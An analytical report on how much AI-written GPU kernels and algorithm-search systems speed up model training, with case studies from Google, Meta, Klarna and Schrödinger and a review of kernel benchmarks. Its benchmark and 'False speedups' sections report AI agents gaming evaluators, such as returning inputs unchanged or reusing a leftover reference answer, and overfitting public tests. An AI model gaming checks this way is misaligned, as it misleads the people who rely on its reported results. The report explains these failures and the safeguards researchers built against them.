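The ceiling applies to one generation of hardware, and new chips can reopen the gap. Tao and colleagues considered moving intermediate results to the CPU's memory during training, but on their B300 chips this would have required about six times the capacity of the link to the CPU. They estimate that the previous generation, which had the same link but slower arithmetic, would have needed about three times its capacity, so faster arithmetic made the link a worse bottleneck. Kernels also need new work when the hardware changes. While moving to Nvidia's newer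 chips, Reflection found that an attention kernel had a correctness problem with one of the sizes its earlier models used, and it changed the model's design partly for that reason. Code optimisation can therefore keep producing gains for years, but some of those gains only recover speed that a new chip already offered in theory.

### Records in matrix multiplication

A method that needs fewer multiplications could in principle get past this ceiling, because utilisation assumes the standard method. AlphaEvolve has contributed to several records of this kind, but none has a reported effect on training time. Novikov and colleagues list 14 combinations of matrix sizes for which it needed fewer multiplications than the best comparable method, and they highlight the result for 4-by-4 matrices. The standard method needs 64 multiplications for two such matrices, and a method based on Volker Strassen's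 work from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. That is only 2% fewer, and they report the number of multiplications, not a running time. The method also relies on complex numbers, whereas language models normally use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes several ordinary multiplications. A later record concerns the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work grows as matrices become very large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of this improvement, and a conventional optimisation method designed by the researchers for the rest. For matrices with 16,000 rows and columns, the change in the exponent alone would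 reduce the work by less than 0.2%. Even that would require a practical algorithm, and the bound does not show that such an algorithm would be faster at the sizes used in training.

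## What gains have other systems and users reported in real use?

Other companies have reported much larger gains than Google's 1%. Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes AI-written kernels that raised an advertising model's training throughput, the amount of data it processes per second, by over 25%. Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, reports that AlphaEvolve doubled the training throughput of one of its largest models. In its May 2026 update, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reports that the system made training roughly four times as fast at Schrödinger, which makes molecular simulation software. None of these gains was on a frontier language model, and at least some of the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

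### Meta's advertising models

KernelEvolve, Meta's algorithm-discovery system, writes kernels, mainly for the models that select which advertisements people see. It searches much like AlphaEvolve, but it also keeps a library of hardware documentation and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. This helps most with MTIA, Meta's AI chip, because public language models were not trained on its manuals.

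The 25% gain, on MTIA chips, is the closest counterpart to Google's 1% because it covers the training of a whole model. With 25% more throughput, the same data takes 20% less time to process. By the simple form of Amdahl's law, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken up at least 20% of training time, or 40% if the new ones were twice as fast. Google's tiling rule probably affected a much smaller share of that time.

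Meta doesn't name the model or describe the kernels it used before. The missing baseline matters because MTIA is a young chip. Meta plans four generations in two years, and a kernel written for one generation runs poorly on the next. If the old kernels were first attempts, an experienced engineer might eventually have achieved much of the 25% gain.

A research paper on the same system, also called *KernelEvolve* (2026), reports that individual kernels became 1.2 to 17 times as fast, with the largest gain for a normalisation kernel on MTIA. Three kernels that prepare raw data for a model became 4.1 to 9.8 times as fast, and one that helps to retrieve candidate advertisements became 1.25 times as fast. The baseline was PyTorch, a library for building models, whose compiler can generate kernels automatically, so a large gain may mean only that nobody had written a specialised kernel for that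 operation.

Some of these speedups also have little to do with training. Meta prepares data on separate machines during training, and the model does this work only when it serves users. The 17-fold speedup of normalisation does apply to training, because it is for the backward pass, but normalisation usually takes a small part of training time. If that kernel took 2% of a run, making it 17 times as fast would shorten the run by 1.9%.

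Meta's main difficulty is the number of kernels it needs. According to *KernelEvolve*, each one takes an expert two to eight weeks per type of chip, and the advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data. Writing all of those for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips would take one engineer roughly 23 to 92 years. KernelEvolve reduces the time per kernel to hours. Many of the kernels it writes would otherwise be slow or missing, which helps explain why its gains are so large.

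Another project at Meta suggests that the company's models had room for improvement even where specialised kernels already existed. PyTorch reports that new kernels for attention and other operations raised a full model's training throughput by over 30% on Nvidia's B200 chips. The new attention kernel was up to twice as fast as the earlier custom kernel in the forward pass and up to 1.6 times as fast in the backward pass. PyTorch credits this improvement to a design that suits the irregular inputs of real workloads. Gains of this size may depend more on Meta's models than on whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

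### Klarna's training pipeline

Klarna's engineers report that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of the company's largest training pipelines and improved model quality, after trying nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. Their statement appears in Google Cloud's launch post, by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. If the figure covers the whole pipeline, as the wording suggests, a training run now takes half as long from end to end.

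The statement leaves out the model size, the chips, the run length, the original throughput and how the engineers scored candidates. Six thousand candidates in three weeks is one every five minutes, so unless many ran at once, the evaluator can have timed only a short stretch of training. The doubling would then hold for a full run only if the rest of the run behaves the same way.

Model quality also improved, which makes the result harder to interpret. Klarna credits "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried", which could mean changes to the model as well as to the code around it. If the new version learns more from the same data, algorithmic efficiency has risen too, and the saving is larger than the doubling suggests. But the old and new versions would then be different models, so the speedup wouldn't be purely a gain in utilisation.

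Klarna's engineers have also written a fuller account of the work. BBD Investors (2026), an anonymous blog and so a weaker source, retells it and lists three kinds of change. The search first introduced mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with less precise numbers that chips can process faster. It also arranged for data to move to the chip while the chip processed earlier data. Later, it accumulated measurements on the GPU and sent them to the CPU only once, at the end, so the GPU no longer had to stop repeatedly to send them.

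If this retelling is right, the doubling is much less surprising. All three techniques are standard in training large language models, so a frontier laboratory would already have most of these gains. The blogger calls Klarna's pipeline well optimised, which seems doubtful if it did not yet use mixed precision. The blogger may have left out the more unusual changes that Klarna's engineers had in mind.

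Klarna faced a constraint that many AI developers don't. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that the new code kept bit-exact reproducibility, meaning that repeated runs give identical results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the answer slightly, and some of the fastest GPU code lets the order vary. AlphaEvolve presumably had to avoid such code, which might have limited the gain.

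Klarna measured the doubling itself, and Google published the figure to promote a product. Google Cloud (2025) had announced a "strategic" partnership with Klarna the previous October. None of this makes the doubling unlikely, but no outside group seems to have checked it.

### Schrödinger's molecular models

Schrödinger trains neural networks, called machine-learned force fields, to predict the energies of molecules and the forces between atoms. The networks learn from accurate but slow quantum-mechanical calculations and then give similar answers much faster. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026) report in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* that the main bottleneck was the Ewald summation, which adds up long-range interactions between atoms.

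The starting code was simple and often used loops that handle one item at a time, but a GPU is fast only when it can work on thousands of items at once. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with batches of matrix multiplications. The evaluator ran each candidate through a full set of correctness tests, including tests on complex systems such as disordered water, and scored it by speed. At first, only 40 of 5,000 candidates were both correct and faster than the original, but the success rate later rose above 60%.

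The best score was nearly 30, compared with 7.9 for the original code, a speedup of about 3.8 times. Sanu and Nawalgaria report a fourfold speedup in both training and inference, but they don't make clear whether the evaluator timed a whole training step or only the Ewald summation. If it timed only the summation, the whole run would speed up by a similar amount only if the summation took nearly all of the time. Training would be about 2.4 times as fast if the summation took 80% of the run, and about 1.6 times as fast if it took half.

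It is also unclear how AlphaEvolve's code compares with expert code. Sanu and Nawalgaria describe the aim as beating existing custom kernels, but they give no timing for such a kernel. They say Schrödinger plans to apply AlphaEvolve to custom GPU kernels next, to see whether it can outperform human engineers. The published speedup is over simple loops, so a good GPU programmer might have achieved much of it. It is just as useful to Schrödinger, which presumably had not found the time or staff to rewrite the code.

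### Frontier laboratories

Google appears to be the only developer to have published a figure for how much AI-written code shortened the training of a frontier language model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and the leading Chinese laboratories don't seem to have released one. This is only weak evidence that their gains are small, because a laboratory has reasons to keep a faster training method secret, and one whose engineers use AI to write code every day may have no reliable baseline for comparison.

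Some AI-written kernels have been added to widely shared software. *Kernel-Smith*, which describes a language model trained to optimise kernels, reports that the maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy accepted some of the model's code. Both programs run models that are already trained, so the kernels are evidence of production use but not of faster training.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Before AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind built two narrower systems that treated the search for an algorithm as a game and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play it. Neither used a language model to edit code.

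AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Its best-known method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices in 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, but it works only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaTensor also found methods for two particular chips, Nvidia's V100 and Google's second-generation TPU, that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual method. But methods of this type need extra additions and memory, and they tend to lose precision. Google DeepMind does not appear to have reported training a model with AlphaTensor's methods.

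AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of processor instructions. It made sorting short lists up to 70% faster, and its routines became part of a standard library for the C++ programming language. It also sped up hashing, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup, by up to 30%. Google estimates that programs use these routines trillions of times a day. But the routines run on ordinary processors, which do little of the arithmetic in AI training, and there seems to be no published training gain from AlphaDev.

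AlphaDev's gain was also smaller in a larger task. Its routines for short lists made sorting only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Amdahl's law applies here too, because a program that sorts a long list uses those routines for only part of the work.

### How much the starting code explains

The reported gains tend to be larger where experts had put less work into the starting code. The table compares the production results with two others that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report from AlphaEvolve customers: the warehouse operator FM Logistic and the supply-chain software maker Kinaxis.

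| User | Starting code | Reported gain | End-to-end training gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Expert-written tiling rule | 1% less training time | Yes |
| Meta, ads model on MTIA | Not described, on a young chip | Over 25% more throughput | Yes, if the figure held for the whole run |
| Klarna | Apparently lacked some standard techniques | Twice the throughput | Probably |
| Schrödinger | Simple loops | About four times as fast | Unclear |
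| Meta, Andromeda ads model on Nvidia chips | "Highly optimized kernels" | Over 60% more throughput | No, inference |
| FM Logistic | Heavily optimised warehouse routes | 10.4% better routing | No |
| Kinaxis | "Highly mature" algorithms | Over 90% less running time | No |

The first four rows and FM Logistic fit the pattern. Google's compiler work also fits, because AlphaEvolve improved by only 0.61% on a rule developed by hand over decades.

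Two rows don't fit. Meta reports over 60% more inference throughput for Andromeda, although the model already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip vendors' own libraries. Meta also notes that these libraries cover common operations such as matrix multiplication but omit many of the custom operations in its models. Andromeda could have had excellent kernels for the common operations and mediocre ones for the rest. A 60% increase in throughput means 37.5% less time for the same work, so the operations with mediocre kernels would have had to take more than a third of the original running time.

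Kinaxis's gains are harder to attribute to poor starting code. The company reported cutting running time by over 90%, a speedup of more than ten times, and improving forecasting accuracy by more than 22%. It describes these as early results on benchmark datasets. Its engineers may have spent years making the algorithms accurate without trying to make them fast, but the company doesn't say so in its statement. Treating every large gain as proof of poor starting code would be circular, because no result could then contradict the pattern. Schrödinger's loops and Google's expert-written rule are better evidence because the descriptions of their code don't depend on the size of the gain.

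How much AlphaEvolve was allowed to change could also explain some of the difference. In Gemini's kernel, it could change only the rule that chose three tile sizes. At Klarna it could apparently rewrite much of a training pipeline, and at Schrödinger it could replace the method of calculation. A frontier laboratory that let a search change more of its training code might gain more than 1%, even though experts had worked on all of that code.

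The customer results are also a selected sample, because Google chose which users to feature and a company whose search found nothing would be unlikely to appear. Some of the featured users give no speedup figure. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, used AlphaEvolve to optimise GPU kernels on its Frontier supercomputer and calls the work "an encouraging first step", but reports no timings. A typical user would probably gain less than Klarna or Schrödinger did.

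The doubling of training speed at Klarna is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory could gain. A run at 40% utilisation would need to reach 80% to double its speed with the same chips and number format, and on some chips even a single large matrix multiplication doesn't get that high. Beam, whose pretraining ran at 21%, would need only 42%, which well-tuned runs of other models have reached. But Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that trained on thousands of chips, and a search that times code on a few chips would miss much of the time such a run can lose to communication and to work divided unevenly among chips.

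## How large are the gains in tests, and do they hold up?

Speedups in tests have been much larger than Google's 1%. AI systems have made individual kernels several times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, and Anthropic reports that one of its models made a small training run about 52 times as fast. As in production, the gains are much smaller when the starting code is good. For attention, which experts have worked especially hard to optimize, the best AI-written kernels are at most about 10% faster on average than the best existing ones.

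### How kernel benchmarks work

The best-known test of AI-written kernels is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems released in February 2025. In each problem, a language model receives working PyTorch code and must write a faster version that does the same thing. The code ranges from a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, to a short chain of operations or a whole model. An evaluator checks that the new code gives the same outputs as the old code on test inputs, then times both.

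Researchers often report results as fast_p, the share of problems on which the new code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the original. In the first evaluation, described in *KernelBench* (2025), language models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of problems on average.

Under the standard rules, the best model as of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. When *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrected two weaknesses in the test, the average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. These averages are geometric means, so one kernel that is twice as fast and another that is half as fast cancel out.

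The bigger weakness was that KernelBench measured speedups against a slow baseline. Nvidia's chips have special units for matrix multiplication, but PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user changes one setting, which slightly reduces precision. KernelBench left the setting off, so a model could get a large speedup by calling Nvidia's standard library with it on, which any developer can do. On the chains of operations, turning the setting on for the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

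The test inputs were also too narrow, because they contained no negative numbers. One problem asked for a faster version of an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which passed the test with a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked every kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs.

The corrected average probably understates what AI can do in practice. Each AI model made five independent attempts at a problem without feedback on its code's speed, whereas an algorithm-discovery system can test and improve thousands of candidates. Developers can also use AI-written code only where it is faster than PyTorch's, as GPT-5.5's was on 65% of the chains and 32% of the whole models. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which may make them impractical for training runs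 already short of memory.

Newer benchmarks use more realistic problems. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench has 235 of them, taken from 124 real models, and includes backward passes, which makes it more relevant to training. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, explain how it scores a kernel. It uses both a baseline time and a limit, which is an estimate of the shortest time the chip could physically achieve:

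score = (baseline − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20. A kernel that takes 40 microseconds is 2.5 times as fast as the baseline. It is 20 microseconds above the limit, while the baseline is 80 above it, so the kernel scores 80 / (20 + 80) = 0.8. The limit also helps catch cheating, since a kernel that appears to beat it has probably skipped some of the required computation.

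*JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems for TPUs. Of these, 33 are adapted from KernelBench and 17 come from production language models and similar systems. Eight of those 17 have hand-optimised kernels to compare against.

### Speedups over ordinary code

Qu and colleagues at Amazon report one of the largest gains across a wide range of problems. Their system, CompoundingKernel, ran over a thousand AI agents at once. On 209 SOL-ExecBench problems, its kernels were 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's PyTorch baseline on average, and on 11 November 2026 it was first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards. Nvidia's site timed the kernels on Nvidia chips, so this is stronger evidence than Amazon's own measurements would be.

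On Amazon's chips, the system's kernels were about 11 times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler. That speedup is about two and a half times Nvidia's figure, mostly because the compiler's code is only about half as fast as the baseline Nvidia uses. Amazon's chips also ran at a higher clock speed than those on Nvidia's site. Both figures are correct, but the Amazon figure alone would give an inflated impression of the kernels.

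Speedups on TPUs are also smaller for production kernels than for plain code. Hong (2026), in *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs*, reports that a system called Autocomp made plain code up to 4.37 times as fast, but production kernels at most 1.41 times as fast. The plain code was written in JAX, a Google library for numerical computing.

A benchmark average can also hide which operations gained the most. Qu and colleagues' kernels were furthest from the physical limit on plain matrix multiplication and on complete layers of a model. Che and Peng (2026), in *KernelBrain*, found a similar pattern when their system optimised six kernels on an Nvidia A100. Its version of an unusual type of convolution (an operation that slides a small filter over data) ran 5.7 to 6.7 times as fast as PyTorch's. But its version of a large linear layer, which is mostly matrix multiplication, reached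 only 76–94% of PyTorch's speed.

A benchmark average gives every problem the same weight, but training spends much more time on matrix multiplication than on unusual convolutions. Nvidia's engineers have already optimised matrix multiplication heavily, so the average is likely to overstate the benefit to training. Qu and colleagues also expect smaller gains for whole models. They plan to put their kernels into software that runs finished models, and note that this software already uses well-tuned kernels.

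### Speedups over expert-written kernels

Some headline figures compare one AI system with another. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system scored 2.10 times as high as OpenEvolve on average, and 14.3 times as high on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models. A kernel scores 100 points if it is as fast as the expert-written one in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. K-Search averaged 56 points and OpenEvolve 27. On the mixture-of-experts kernel, K-Search scored 44 and OpenEvolve 3, so K-Search's kernel was still less than half as fast as the expert's.

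Each system had only 120 attempts, and a longer search might have come closer. K-Search did better on an operation from AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Its kernel took 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the best entry in a public contest. But Cao and colleagues timed it on their own machine after the contest closed, and small differences between machines could account for part of that 4% lead.

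Experts can also remain far ahead on a single difficult kernel. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports that Google's system for writing TPU kernels achieved an average speedup of 1.62 times on 50 tasks. But a human expert made ragged paged attention 4.65 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.42 times for the system. This form of attention handles texts of different lengths whose data is stored in scattered blocks of memory.

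Other tests show large gains even over expert-written code. In *FastKernels* (2026), four AI agents wrote kernels that were on average between 1.6 and 6.6 times as fast as those in widely used production software, counting only the operations they got right. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of AI agents wrote kernels for Kimi Delta Attention, a newer alternative to standard attention. On an AMD chip, the team's kernel was 3.01 times as fast as the one in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. On Nvidia's B200, the team's kernel was 3.44 times as fast as FlashKDA, a specialised kernel for the same operation. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to know how often the agents would do as well.

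The amount of effort behind "expert-written" code evidently varies a lot. Engineers have had much less time to optimise Kimi Delta Attention than standard attention, which they have rewritten for several generations of chips. Standard attention is therefore a better test of whether AI can improve code that people have worked on for years.

### Attention kernels

FlashAttention-4, the latest version of FlashAttention, is designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Its main rival is the attention kernel in cuDNN, a closed-source Nvidia library. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that both took months of manual work.

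AVO is an Nvidia system in which an AI agent decides what to read, change and test. It ran for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions of an attention kernel. Language models normally use causal attention, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For this type, the final kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN. For non-causal attention on shorter texts, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

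The team used the same configurations to guide the search and to time the final kernel. This is a weaker test than Google's test of its tiling rule, which used shapes the search had not seen. But the improvements carried over to grouped-query attention, a common variant that uses less memory. After the agent worked for another 30 minutes, the adapted kernel beat cuDNN by up to 7.0% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3%.

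Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, tested attention on a much wider range of configurations. Their system, KernelSeek, wrote one kernel for Nvidia's previous generation of chips and another for Blackwell. On average, the first was 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and the second was 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. But cuDNN was often faster than FlashAttention, and compared with the fastest alternative available for each configuration, the averages fell to 1.10 and 1.07.

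Many of the remaining gains were on less common configurations. Some of the Blackwell kernel's largest gains were on very short operations, where launching the kernel takes much of the time. It was 2% faster than the best available kernel on configurations taken from production models, but 8% slower on configurations in the style of the FlashAttention papers.

| Test | Speedup over a weaker baseline | Speedup over a stronger baseline |
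|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on KernelBench | 1.43 (PyTorch, default setting) | 0.88 (PyTorch, faster setting, with stricter checks) |
| CompoundingKernel | About 11 (PyTorch's compiler) | 4.4 (Nvidia's optimised PyTorch) |
| K-Search | 2.10 (OpenEvolve) | 0.56 (FlashInfer) |
| Autocomp | Up to 4.37 (plain JAX) | Up to 1.41 (production kernels) |
| KernelSeek on Blackwell | 1.46 (FlashAttention-4) | 1.07 (fastest available) |
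| AVO, causal attention | Up to 1.105 (FlashAttention-4) | Up to 1.035 (cuDNN) |

The attention results would have only a small effect on training. AVO's published timings cover the forward pass, and KernelSeek's kernels have no backward pass. Suppose attention takes 20% of a training run and the forward pass is a third of that. A 10.5% faster forward kernel would then shorten the run by about 0.6%. If the developer already used cuDNN and the new kernel were 3.5% faster, the run would be about 0.2% shorter.

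### False speedups

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, and then had to correct them. A user on X had found that one 100-fold speedup came from exploiting the evaluator. According to Qu and colleagues, the new kernel could pass the test without doing the calculation because the reference program had left its answer in memory that was then reused.

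This kind of failure still happens. When Nvidia's researchers ran their own AI agents on SOL-ExecBench, they rejected 14.5% of the submissions for gaming the test. Qu and colleagues caught their agents doing it too. The typical kernel from their system is about 7,000 lines long, which makes the code difficult to check by hand.

They responded with automatic checks that the agents could not change. Before anyone submits a new best kernel, these checks run it on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme values, and repeat the tests with fresh random inputs. In one case, the fastest kernel was correct on every standard input but failed on extreme ones. The team replaced it with a reliable version, and the speedup for that problem fell from 1.62 to 0.48, slower than the baseline. These precautions make the later results more credible than Sakana's original claims, although testing can't prove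 that a kernel is always correct.

Random variation in timing can also look like progress. Before KernelSeek, Oliaro and colleagues built a fully autonomous system that kept a new kernel only if it beat the old one by more than the expected noise. The system timed one piece of code 54 times, and one of those timings was fast enough to count as an improvement. The final "best" kernel was identical to one from eight steps earlier.

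A search that keeps the fastest of thousands of candidates tends to pick ones that happened to run faster than usual when they were timed. The winner needs to be timed again, especially if the claimed gain is only a few percent. Timing noise is much less of a concern for a kernel that is four times as fast.

### What the search changes

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The tasks were mathematical problems and programming contests, so the results may not apply exactly to kernels. The most common type of edit adjusted the program's numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score, but the systems did not concentrate on them. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

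Higher scores also did not always mean better programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took the contest programs that had done best on public tests and ran them on the private tests used for judging. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs suited the public tests too closely. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost about 1,600 even though its public score had risen.

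Tuning numerical settings can be worthwhile, as AlphaEvolve's tiling rule shows, but the gains will probably transfer less well to other models and chips than gains from a better method.

Several kernel searches made most of their progress early. In CompoundingKernel, the first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the improvement in score. Oliaro and colleagues' autonomous system made all its real progress in the first 35 of 133 steps, and its kernel reached only about half the speed of FlashAttention-3. Running the same search for longer may therefore add little.

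KernelSeek got further with human guidance. People sent it 162 messages, many of which were short questions about where the time was going or whether a supposed limit was real. In one experiment, an automated search improved a Blackwell kernel to 78% of FlashAttention-4's speed and then stalled. When a person asked where the remaining time went, the agent looked outside the kernel for the first time and found that the rest of the gap came from the CPU copying data slowly.

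Oliaro and colleagues conclude that such systems need better questions more than more information. The evidence is limited because they ran each system only once and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related task. AVO also shows that an agent can beat FlashAttention-4 without a person asking questions, although the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code and had an automatic supervisor to redirect it when it got stuck.

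Qu and colleagues think reliable measurement is the main limit on how far a search can scale. Early on, their agents queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time. Changes such as compiling code before reserving a chip raised the number of candidates tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. They describe a different approach in Google's DuoDiscover, where many agents improve code against substitute tests that take less compute. That approach works only if the substitutes predict real performance.

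It is also hard to tell which search method is best. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that researchers often compare these systems on too few runs to separate real improvements from luck. No system was reliably best across the models and problems they tried, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods. K-Search's 2.10-fold advantage over OpenEvolve, based on three runs per kernel, is therefore weak evidence that its method would do best elsewhere.

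### Timing a small training run

A test can also time an entire training run, so a faster kernel counts only if it shortens the whole run. In one such test, Anthropic asks an AI model to speed up the code that trains a small model. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

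A run that originally took 100 minutes would take 33 minutes after Claude Opus 4's changes, 25 after the person's and just under 2 after Claude Mythos Preview's. This is strong evidence that AI models have become much better at optimising code. The human figure describes how long it takes to reach a modest target, a fourfold speedup, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a human engineer. An expert with several weeks might achieve a much larger speedup.

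The human figure also suggests that the starting code was slow, because few frontier developers would leave a fourfold speedup in their training code if one engineer could find it in a day. If Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain came entirely from using the same hardware more fully, the original code must have run at less than 2% of the hardware's peak speed (100% / 52 = 1.9%). A frontier run at 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Some of Mythos Preview's gain may have come from using less precise numbers or doing less arithmetic, but a frontier laboratory will already have made many of those changes too.

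The nanoGPT speedrun starts from much better code. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time, and each new record builds on earlier ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents, given the code for one record, can match the speed of the next. Agents based on leading models of the time, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, struggled to do so even with a detailed description of the changes people had made.

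These results are from June 2025, around the time Claude Opus 4 sped up Anthropic's training code threefold. The comparison isn't exact because the models were different, but it fits the idea that the quality of the starting code matters a lot. Newer models would probably do much better on the speedrun, but copying a known improvement is still easier than finding one, because someone else has already shown that it works.

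### From small tests to large training runs

A kernel that does well in a test may fail as part of a larger program. *FastKernels* tests this by combining AI-written kernels. AI agents had beaten the production version on 71 of the large operations they attempted. But when the smaller operations inside them also used AI-written kernels, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results. For two of the agents, the kernels that still worked lost 12–14% of their speedup. For one part of an image-recognition model, the speedup over the production version fell from 30.3 times to 7.2 times.

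Size can also cause errors. One of Qu and colleagues' kernels used less precise numbers to speed up a backward pass. It passed every test in the benchmark but failed on some other shapes, because its rounding errors grew as it added up longer lists of numbers. Fixing this initially reduced the speedup from 5.73 times to 4.17 times, although later versions reached 15.2 times. A developer who tested only small matrices might not notice such an error until a large model trained badly.

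Many AI-written kernels also work well only for the shapes used in the test. As with Google's tiling rule, this matters less within one long training run than when the developer moves on to the next model.

Kernel benchmarks normally run on one chip, so they leave out communication between chips. A small training run may leave it out too. Code that is 52 times as fast on a single machine could spend most of its time waiting if thousands of chips had to exchange data at every step.

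Changes to the learning process are the hardest to transfer from small tests to large training runs. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contestant can win with faster code or with a method that needs less training to reach the target. Such a method might help a small model but not a large one. It could also make a run unstable after weeks of training, a problem that would not appear in a contest lasting minutes.

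*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some improvements help mainly at large scale, so a search that used only small models could reject a valuable method as well as accept a useless one. A developer can check for this by training models of several sizes with the old and new methods and seeing whether the gain shrinks or grows. But each comparison takes far more computing than timing a kernel, and the largest models, where the result matters most, require the most computing to test.

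## How do the gains compare with a year of ordinary progress?

Cutting training time by 1% is worth about three days of ordinary progress in algorithms, if the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. That rate is very uncertain: published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so the same 1% could be worth anywhere from eight days to less than one. Researchers also disagree about what drives the improvement, which affects what kind of progress a faster kernel should be compared with.

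### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate it as the part of AI's improvement that growth in training compute doesn't account for. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth left over after counting extra workers and machines. Any error in the compute figures or in the assumed effect of compute therefore affects the efficiency estimate.

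The usual reference is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which gives a rate of about 3 times a year. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that other researchers or they themselves had tested on predicting text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by a steady percentage every year, and fitted the rate of increase to the data. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and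 6.3 a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5 and 64.

The interval is wide partly because models grew larger as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The estimate is too low if the developers with the best methods also trained the largest models, and too high if they trained the smallest. Parker Whitfill, who studied this bias, argued that the true rate could be several times slower.

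Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training computation:

capability = *k* × ln(computation) + *b*

In this equation, *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share methods and data but differ in size. The average value was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

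This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family supplies *k*. The first two families give rates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×. A low *k* means extra computation helped less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1× to 50× a year, where 1× would mean no progress.

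Anson Ho, the lead author on both studies, wrote in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that his best guess for the rate was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He described the evidence as "pretty shoddy". His figure includes post-training, the stages after pretraining. The published estimates capture post-training poorly because developers reveal little about how much compute they spend on it.

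Several other estimates are close to 3 or 4 times a year, but they don't independently confirm the same number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. One of the three is based on the falling price of running finished models, and that price can change for reasons unrelated to training.

### Catching up with an existing model

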